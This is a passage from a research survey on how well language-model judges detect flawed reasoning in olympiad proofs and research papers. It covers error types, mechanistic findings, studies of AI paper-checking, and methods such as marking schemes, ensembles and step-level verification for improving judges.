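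A person who reads a solution line by line can accept each line without working out independently what it should say. Naik and colleagues found two forms of this failure when they read LLM judges' explanations for accepting flawed olympiad proofs. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed step and declares it valid, as gpt-oss-120B did with an invalid combination of inequalities. In the second, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When another proof left out some cases, gpt-oss-120B invented the missing justification and passed the proof.

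The difference matters because a judge that repairs a proof has shown that it can do the mathematics. Its mistake is to credit the writer with an argument the writer did not make. Naik and colleagues report that both failures were prevalent in all the models they examined, but give no counts.

To find out whether gpt-oss-120B could detect the errors it missed, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts for it. The agent worked with 140 flawed proofs, whose errors GPT-5 Mini had identified using correct solutions and grading guidelines. It produced 12 general prompts, and for all but a few of the proofs, at least one prompt helped gpt-oss-120B find the error. One of the most successful prompts makes use of the judge's habit of silently repairing errors by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

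These results count against the idea that the model missed the errors because it lacked the necessary mathematics, but they do not show that it could find errors reliably. The agent had developed the prompts on the same proofs, and finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is much easier than finding it with a single prompt. Even the strictest prompt found only 108 of the errors. Some prompts also led the judge to reject many correct proofs, up to 37% of them. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 descriptions of the errors.

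The same 12 prompts also worked to some extent for other models. The smaller gpt-oss-20B detected errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of the errors they detected matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions.

Laddha and colleagues describe a similar failure in judges that were given the correct answer. They compared one-word verdicts with verdicts after step-by-step reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 96% to 86%. The extra errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct reasoning but a wrong conclusion. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion. One-word verdicts were also better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways. However, the prompt for one-word verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer, so the difference may come from the instructions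 as much as from the reasoning. Reasoning often helped on other tasks. For example, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 71% to 95%.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They used short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers, and paired each problem with a worked solution. A correct solution might end "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers changed the sum, the final answer or both, and had the models complete a statement about whether the solution was valid.

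All four models added the numbers with 100% accuracy. When only the equation's result or only the final answer was wrong, most of the models usually detected the error. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B correctly classified both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in about 99% of cases, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B did so in about 60%. When the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."), all the models struggled badly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's success rate fell to 12% because it usually classified the flawed solution as valid.

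The models seem to have missed these errors because they compared the two figures with each other instead of checking the sum. Attention heads are the components of a language model that pass information from one part of the text to another. In the lower and middle layers, the researchers found heads that responded to whether the digits in the sum and the final answer matched, and called them "consistency heads". To test these heads, they ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places, but replaced the activity of six consistency heads with activity recorded when the two figures had differed. The model then detected many more of the errors. Replacing the activity of six randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

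The correct sum became available too late for the model to use in the comparison. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the sum from the model's internal activity, and it succeeded only in the higher layers, after the comparison. When they copied activity from layer 22 into layer 1, where the later layers could use it, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall much.

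This is the most direct evidence that a model can compute the right answer and still not use it to check a solution. It also fits the experiments with inserted errors. Those errors often contradict the text around them, so a model can catch them just by comparing the two. But the experiment covers only single-digit addition in small models that had to give a verdict immediately. Bertolazzi and colleagues caution that the results may differ for larger models and harder problems.

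### Models that reason at length

Many of the judges in these experiments were small or gave their verdicts after little or no reasoning. The mechanism Bertolazzi and colleagues found should matter less for a model that reasons at length. Once such a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the correct sum is part of the text it is processing, and every layer can use it when the model compares the figures. Catching the error then depends on the model working out the sum itself rather than copying it from the solution.

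Naik and colleagues found repeated and silently repaired steps in models that reason before answering, including gpt-oss-120B, which suggests that copying remains a problem. More reasoning gives a judge more opportunity both to check a step and to justify it. A stronger model might repair gaps more readily, though none of these studies measured this. Of the four explanations, the failure to check independently has the most direct support for reasoning models, but how often it occurs is unknown.

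Judges may also miss errors because they cannot solve the problem themselves. Reasoning lets a model solve more problems, but not all of them, and on a new research problem the judge may be no better than the writer. Inexpensive judges of olympiad proofs seem to benefit from a reference solution, which fits this explanation.

The case for a general tendency to accept is weaker. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt for strict step-by-step grading, most models' false acceptance rates fell close to zero, but the models rejected many correct proofs. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting fell by 27 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may miss that a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. With ordinary prompts, the smaller models' false acceptance rates were on average 13 percentage points higher than those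 of the leading models, while their false rejection rates were almost the same. Leniency in reasoning models therefore varies with both the prompt and the model.

Style still affects reasoning models, but there is little direct evidence that it accounts for many missed errors in mathematics. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for longer, more assertive or more attractively formatted answers, and found that even strong judges were susceptible, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. These biases change which of two answers a judge prefers, which is different from missing a wrong step in a proof.

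The four explanations don't account for every disagreement with experts. In *RealMath-Eval*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro found students' errors but deducted fewer marks for them than the examiners did.

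## AI checks of research papers in practice

Mathematicians now use language models to look for mistakes in research papers, and the models often find real ones. In October 2026, a team at MathArena reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had found a major error in 41 of 793 recent mathematics papers. Results like this are the strongest evidence against the claim that LLM judges miss flawed reasoning. They show much less about how many errors the models miss, which researchers seldom measure.

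### Searching for counterexamples

The MathArena team (Dekoninck, Gehrunger and colleagues) used GPT-6.1 Sol to check papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work without peer review. Gehrunger describes the method in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. Every counterexample was also verified and classified by severity, but Gehrunger does not specify whether people or models did this.

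| Class | Meaning | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | The intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | A central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Suppose a paper states that every prime number is odd, to which 2 is a counterexample. If the rest of the paper makes clear that the statement covers only primes above 2, this is an edge case. If 2 was overlooked but can simply be excluded, the error is minor. The error is major only if excluding 2 makes a central claim of the paper fail. Most of the counterexamples were edge cases or minor errors, so a high share of papers with some flaw does not mean that most of the results are wrong.

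Gehrunger offers two explanations for the fall in major errors. The more likely one is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. The fall may also be partly because more of the recent papers contain AI-generated arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to spot. In August and September, authors began acknowledging AI use in over a quarter of arXiv papers.

These explanations have opposite implications. Under the first, the papers have improved, while under the second, the checker has become less effective. The reported rates can't distinguish between them. Ignoring false reports:

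reported rate = share of papers with a major error × share of those errors found

If 10% of the earlier papers had a major error and the model found 60% of them, the reported rate would be 6%. A later rate of 1.5% could mean that 2.5% of papers now had a major error and the model still found 60% of them. It could also mean that 10% still had one and the model found only 15% of them. Inserting known errors into papers from both periods would help distinguish these possibilities.

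The later figure is also based on just two papers, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in the share of papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is stronger evidence of a change.

### When people check the reported errors

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar areas of mathematics. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. In some cases, there were counterexamples to stated theorems. Five is a small number, though. If only half of all such flags were real, five in a row would still be real about 3% of the time.

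One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly but that the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. MathArena's method would probably not find this kind of mistake, because a true theorem has no counterexample even if its published proof is invalid.

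*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured both how many of a checker's flags were real errors and how many errors it missed. The researchers built the checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and claims that contradict the reported results. A second copy re-examines each one and removes those it considers false alarms. The researchers told both to ignore novelty, experimental design and writing quality.

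An AI checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. Rejecting every flagged paper would eliminate nearly all of them, so the checker's output is useful mainly as a list of possible mistakes to check.

The researchers themselves examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Each of these papers had at least one flag that the checker rated potentially serious, so precision may differ in other papers.

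In one confirmed mistake, a paper overstated a dataset's size by a factor of 100, which the model recognised from memory. It also flagged a step in a proof about networks of connected points. The proof assumed that if two networks produced the same unordered collection of values, each point must have the same value in both. This doesn't follow, because swapping the values of two points leaves the collection unchanged.

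The checker was less reliable at judging which mistakes were serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it rated 76 as potentially serious and the researchers rated 86 that way, with 62 rated so by both. The checker found the researchers' other 24 but rated them as less important. Gemini 3 Pro had similar difficulty in *RealMath-Eval*.

Bianchi and colleagues measured recall, the share of actual mistakes that the checker flags, by inserting 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60.0%. It found 66.7% of the mathematical errors, 61.9% of those in tables and figures, 55.9% of those in the text and 53.8% of wrong cross-references. The common claim implies the reverse order, but with so few errors in each category, the differences could be chance.

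### When the experts' solutions are wrong

A model can also expose an expert's mistake by solving the problem independently. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50.

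The researchers first thought Astra had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found broken evaluations when experts regraded leading physics benchmarks.

In this test, Astra solved problems rather than judging solutions. The researchers graded its numerical answers against the experts' answers because they decided that an LLM judge would introduce another source of error. But the result matters for reference-guided grading, because a judge that trusted the faulty solutions would have marked correct work wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges usually follow a wrong reference.

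The researchers re-examined the experts' solutions because Astra's answers disagreed with them, so this method would miss a mistake that Astra and an expert both made. Astra's objections were also sometimes wrong. Without web access, it solved 46 problems but wrongly rejected two others as impossible.

### How many errors the models miss

Precision does not measure missed errors. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it did not flag, and stresses that a paper is not necessarily correct just because the AI found no errors. To measure recall, researchers need a complete list of the errors in a paper, which does not exist for most research papers.

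Models can be tested on papers whose errors are already public. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators confirmed the errors. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors and its precision was 6.1%. The other models scored close to zero. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

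The low precision may understate how many of o3's reports were correct. If SPOT counts a report as correct only when it matches a listed error, real but unlisted mistakes would count as false alarms. The two rates imply that o3 found about 19 of the 91 listed errors and reported roughly 300 problems in total, or fewer than four per paper. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported slightly more per paper, and most of the problems it reported were real. Unlisted mistakes do not affect the low recall, which is measured only against the 91 known errors.

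Newer systems seem to miss fewer deliberately inserted errors, although the tests used different errors and papers. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they tended to miss different errors. Combining their reports would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

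All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Judges had similar trouble with missing qualifications in short explanations and missing cases in olympiad proofs.

| Source of the errors | Checker | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 91 publicly known errors (SPOT) | o3, best of the models tested | 21% |
| 90 errors inserted into machine-learning papers | Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker | 60% |
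| 100 errors inserted into psychology papers | Best system in Litvak's test | 71% |
| Errors inserted into manuscripts in controlled trials | Human reviewers | 25–33% |

The human figures come from earlier trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). These figures suggest that a model can miss many errors and still find more than a typical reviewer, but the rows can't be used to rank the results because each test used different papers and errors. SPOT is the only test based on natural errors, and it also used the oldest models.

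The choice of model can matter more than the difference between these tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models received the same prompt, yet their detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. A claim that AI does or does not catch errors in papers therefore means little without the name of the model.

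Even a model with a perfect score on tests like these might miss errors that no reader has noticed yet. Those may be harder to find than the errors in SPOT, which somebody had already noticed, or inserted errors, which somebody had to think of.

### A false result that every model first accepted

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked several models about four published economics papers with errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct. The four included Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. One of its propositions was false, but the error went unnoticed for about 40 years.

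At one point in his proof, Tirole argues that as a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach its level in a simpler economy. He overlooks the possibility that capital shrinks to zero at the same time and the interest rate grows without limit. The table shows how three companies' models responded to the opening question about each paper.

| Paper | Google's Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Correction or critique first public |
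|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1985 | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Accepted the result, but found gaps elsewhere in the proof | 2025 |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | Accepted the proof | Called it essentially correct, but noted an unjustified step | Found the error | 2023 |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim | 2025 |
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Found the gaps | 2020 |

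The proof in the Kocherlakota paper wrongly assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down to a limit must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin √*t* for *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on is a counterexample, because it keeps moving between −1 and 1 but in smaller and smaller steps. ChatGPT Pro supplied a similar counterexample and a correct proof of the original proposition. Toda considered this proof more elegant than the published correction.

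Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That describes the Tirole case but is too strong for the other papers, since ChatGPT Pro found the errors in two proofs at the first request. But those corrections had been public for years, so ChatGPT Pro may have reproduced them from its training data. The Miao and Wang case differs because it depended on the definition of a bubble and the opening question directed the models to the disputed claim.

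Some models did better on the Tirole case when given help. Toda turned off ChatGPT Pro's memory and web search, then asked why the interest rate had to approach the expected level. ChatGPT Pro recognised that the proof did not justify this. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample that differed from the published one, with a complete proof. The review tool Refine also constructed a counterexample with few hints, although it left out some details. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to construct one but failed.

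### A search and a verdict are different tasks

Toda's results and MathArena's may differ partly because the researchers posed the question differently. Toda began by asking whether a proof was correct. A model can answer yes after following the proof's argument and repeating its mistake, as Naik and colleagues saw in judges of olympiad proofs. The MathArena study had GPT-6.1 Sol look for a counterexample to the theorem, which encouraged reasoning independent of the proof.

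This is only a partial test of the idea. Toda asked for a counterexample after drawing attention to the faulty step, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT Pro would have found one if Toda had asked for it at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol is also a newer model.

A reported error is also easier to verify than a score. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if a model reports that a lemma fails when *n* = 2 and shows the calculation, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. A score of 9 out of 10 gives the reader nothing comparable to check, so they have to trust the judge or grade the work again.

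False alarms are less of a problem when an expert reviews each flag. At the precision Bianchi and colleagues measured, the expert would discard about one flag in six. A program that used the same flags to reject solutions automatically would reject some correct ones. Missed errors are a problem in both settings because they produce no flag.

A model that can find a deep error after a long search may still give unreliable scores. Developers who use judges in training may need verdicts on thousands of solutions, with limited reasoning for each. The MathArena results show that current models can detect serious flaws in research mathematics under favourable conditions, but the results don't measure how often quick grading accepts incorrect solutions.

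### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on.

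The public accounts of the withdrawal show that the model wrote a faulty proof and that OpenAI's checks before publication, whatever they were, did not stop it. They do not establish that an LLM judge examined the manuscripts and accepted them, so they are not enough to count this case as a failure by an LLM judge.

The manuscripts had not all received the same checks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An argument invalidated by a sign error would fail Lean's check, so the withdrawn work presumably had no complete Lean proof. OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the level of verification varied, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI's announcement,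 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also mentions a protocol for revising the papers.

By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in research mathematics. That count covers only the errors that people or models had found in the first four days, and doesn't measure how many remained in the results without a Lean proof.

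## Methods that make judges better at checking reasoning

Developers can improve a judge by giving it more information, splitting its task into narrower checks, combining several verdicts or training a model to grade. Each method can reduce errors, but some mostly make the judge harsher, so it rejects more correct work as well as more flawed work. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every step, and the judge only has to assess what the proof assistant can't check.

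### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Judges in the FBI study missed fewer errors when they had a reference solution, and Krumdick and colleagues found that reference solutions help most on questions the judge can't answer itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compares reference solutions with marking schemes, which list what earns and loses marks on a particular problem. Six models marked 435 competition proofs on a scale of 0 to 7, with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far, on average, their marks were from the experts'.

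| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did, and only o3 improved further when given both. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised the marks that all six models gave, by 0.3 to 0.8 on average. This helped o3, which had been marking slightly too low, but made four of the others less accurate because they were already marking too high.

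The extra material made o3 better at telling strong proofs from weak ones, not just stricter. Without it, o3 overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 marks by an average of 1.7 marks. With it, o3 gave the best proofs 0.8 marks more than before.

Some of the improvement came from matching these particular graders. The experts and o3 used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the reference solutions. These schemes set out what a proof needs and how much the graders deduct for a gap. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its marks agreed less well with the experts'.

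The final design, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both materials. This reduced the average error only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93 marks, for five times as many runs. Asking o3 to list the proof's errors and decide whether it was correct before marking it increased the average error to 1.07 marks, although the same procedure helped the weaker o4-mini.

ProofGrader was also useful for choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a judge picked one. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 marks, compared with 2.48 for a judge that could only rate proofs as correct or incorrect. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

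Many problems have a published solution but no marking scheme. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce the scheme itself, in a five-step procedure:

1. Group the known solutions to the problem by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the solution being marked.
3. Break the reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven marks among them.
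5. Look for errors, including contradictions with the reference solution, and award the marks.

They tested the procedure on models' solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads, after removing most of the solutions that had scored 0. A single request without a reference solution gave an average error of 2.32 marks. Adding a reference solution but no marking scheme reduced the error only to 2.27. The full procedure reduced it to 1.49, and a version that gave marks for proving particular intermediate results reduced it to 1.26.

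The single-request judge was a weak baseline. Giving every solution the experts' average mark would have produced an error of 1.87, which is smaller than the judge's. The judge's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.67, so it ranked the solutions fairly well, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 marks.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that even this judge could separate complete solutions from incomplete ones. The procedure mainly improved the grading of partial credit, which matters less to someone who only needs a pass or fail. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because averaging repeated runs of the single request brought no consistent gain. Three of the five steps depend only on the problem, so the judge needs only two requests for each further solution to the same problem.

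Neither method can be used on a new research problem with no known solution, and the QEDBench results suggest that even a detailed rubric for each problem is not always enough.

### Separate judges for separate faults

A judge that looks for one kind of fault has a simpler task than one that assesses the whole solution. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), using IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level problems with definite answers, such as the largest constant for which an inequality holds. On 80 human-labelled solutions, a single judge assessing the whole solution agreed poorly with the labels.

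One method uses five judges. The first compares the final answer with the correct answer. The other four each look for a particular fault: generalising from a few examples, leaving a logical gap, using rounded numbers where exact ones are needed, or calculating wrongly. A solution passes only if all five judges pass it.

Sheng and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.93 for the five judges. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

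F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The individual scores ranged from 1.00 for the final-answer judge to 0.80 for the calculation judge. Their average does not measure the accuracy of the combined verdict. If each of the four fault-finding judges wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, and their errors were independent, the four together would reject about 19%. These judges look for faults that the researchers had often seen in pilot studies, so an unusual mistake might pass all five judges.

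### Running code to check calculations

The IneqMath judge that used code was the weakest of the five. An LLM picks out the numerical calculations in a solution and translates them into Python, which a computer then runs. The published figures imply that 48 of the 80 solutions were in the positive class and 32 in the negative class, and that the judge misclassified 22 of the 32 negatives. A judge that called every solution positive would have had an F1 of 0.75, not far below this judge's 0.80.

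The main problem is probably that the LLM chose the wrong expressions or translated them badly, not Python's arithmetic. Rounding may also have caused some errors, which the researchers tried to reduce by encouraging the use of SymPy, a program for exact algebra.

Code is more dependable than an LLM judge when the task is only to compare two final answers. *MathArena* (2025) describes a program that converts answers into SymPy expressions and tests whether they are equal. This test can match 1/√2 with √2/2, which a text comparison would miss. An LLM judge then provides a second check. For proofs, *MathArena* relied on human experts because its researchers considered automatic grading inadequate at the time.

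Code can also disprove a general claim by finding a counterexample. But testing a formula on a million numbers does not prove that it holds for every number, so a judge still has to assess the general argument.

### Several prompts and several judges

Naik and colleagues tested judges without giving them reference solutions or marking schemes, which are also unavailable when checking new mathematics. Averaged over three sets of olympiad-level proofs and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt could matter more than the model, since the strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by more than twice the 11.1-point gap between those two models.

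The smaller models were also up to 25 percentage points less likely than leading ones to give the same verdict each time when they judged the same proof three times.

To make the small models more reliable, the researchers combined 12 verdicts on each proof. Five came from repeated runs of a general grading prompt and seven from specialised prompts, such as one for checking each step and one for checking how the proof uses theorems. The method accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. Claude Code developed the prompts and the voting rule by testing them on 200 proofs, and the researchers chose the final version using another 400.

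The method improved all four small models, although Claude Code had developed it using only gpt-oss-120B. Naik and colleagues give the largest gain in balanced accuracy as 9.1 points, but their own example shows a gain of 9.7, with Qwen3.5-35B rising from 75.5% to 85.2% on ProofBench. That model also gave the same verdict all three times in 92% of cases, up from 77%. Both false acceptances and false rejections fell, so the method did more than make the judges stricter. It needs 12 requests per proof instead of one.

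If the 12 verdicts were independent, the gain would be much larger. Suppose each verdict is favourable for 90% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones. At least 8 of 12 independent verdicts would then be favourable for 99.6% of sound proofs but only 6% of flawed ones, so balanced accuracy would rise from 75% to about 97%. Real verdicts tend to be wrong about the same proofs, so repeating them cannot correct those shared mistakes.

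Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this reduces the value of extra judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information about the average error rate as this number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The researchers created ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each, and had each judge pick the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On 400 of the answer pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Although these three models came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

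Using different models or prompts does not always make judges' errors independent. On the main test set, judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different styles. Naik and colleagues' specialised prompts differ more from one another, which may be why they helped.

More independent judges do not necessarily produce better verdicts. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3% without the others.

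Hossain and colleagues tested preferences between answers, not verdicts on proofs, but Grayzel's results suggest that judges of proofs share errors too. All three inexpensive judges accepted about 7% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.5%. Three favourable verdicts are still better evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

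### Checking a proof in small pieces

A judge checking a long proof must keep track of many statements, and a later step may depend on a slightly different version of an earlier result. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by having an LLM rewrite the proof as separate blocks in ordinary language. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them.

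The LLM then checks each block on its own, assuming that the earlier results the block uses are correct. In another request, it decides which reported problems are serious enough to count. The process can run several times, and a proof passes only if it is accepted in every run.

One olympiad solution shows how this can help. An early part proves that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later part uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because a set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The judge detected the error when the earlier result was written out next to the argument that relied on it.

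An LLM may repair a gap while rewriting a proof, much as Naik and colleagues' judges repaired proofs without saying so. The method therefore includes an optional check that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs with either the block method or an ordinary prompt, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Rewriting the proof helped even when the model then checked it in a single request, so the benefit did not come only from dividing the work.

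The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. The block method found more of these errors than the ordinary prompt did, but both still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Their false alarm rates on these papers are uncertain, because some of the reports that matched no disclosed error may have been correct.

A smaller test used 16 AI-written solutions to research problems. Expert referees had agreed about these solutions, which contained 24 errors. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the block method and 54% with the ordinary prompt, a difference of about three errors. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compile the errors the referees had identified and to decide which reports matched them, so these figures also depend partly on an LLM's judgment.

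*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a stricter method, in which an AI agent must expand each step of a proof into a more detailed argument. The agent records which facts come from the proof and which come from outside it. It can approve a step only if it proves or precisely cites every outside result, and it can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific error. If it stops making progress on the remaining steps, it rejects the proof.

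The test used just 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The table shows average results over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 of 11 | 7.7 of 10 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 of 11 | 9 of 10 | 18 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

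The strict agent rejected every flawed proof, but overall it did only as well as the simpler sentence-by-sentence check. There were only ten flawed proofs, so its perfect result on them is consistent with an agent that would accept up to about 26% of flawed proofs.

The three valid proofs it rejected depended on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two involved matrices described in the problem as positive semidefinite. The formal definition allows zeros on the diagonal, which would cause a division by zero in the proofs, but specialists assume that the diagonal entries are positive. A human referee could quickly settle this kind of objection, but an automatic system would reject the proof.

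Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps. The problems and expert comments were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Even so, the result leaves it unclear whether strict step-level checking is better than a good prompt.

### Judges trained on expert grades

Developers can also train a judge on proofs that experts have marked. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, first measured how well untrained judges assessed 888 proofs of university-level problems. They selected proofs on which a smaller judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so the test is harder than a random sample. The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed sufficiently with the experts' analysis.

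| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

They then trained the last of these models, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 expert assessments. Most of the selected proofs were flawed, and a judge trained only on them could learn to reject nearly everything. The researchers therefore added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. Training rewarded the judge for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts'.

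The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. It scored 82.1 on proofs kept out of the training set, measured as the harmonic mean of the shares of valid proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected. Kong and colleagues report that this was well above GPT-5.5's score. The untrained model's score of 55.0 came from a different test, on the 888 proofs, and the gain reflects both training and the requirement of eight acceptances. The judge may do less well on unfamiliar problems, because its training proofs addressed the same problems as the benchmark.

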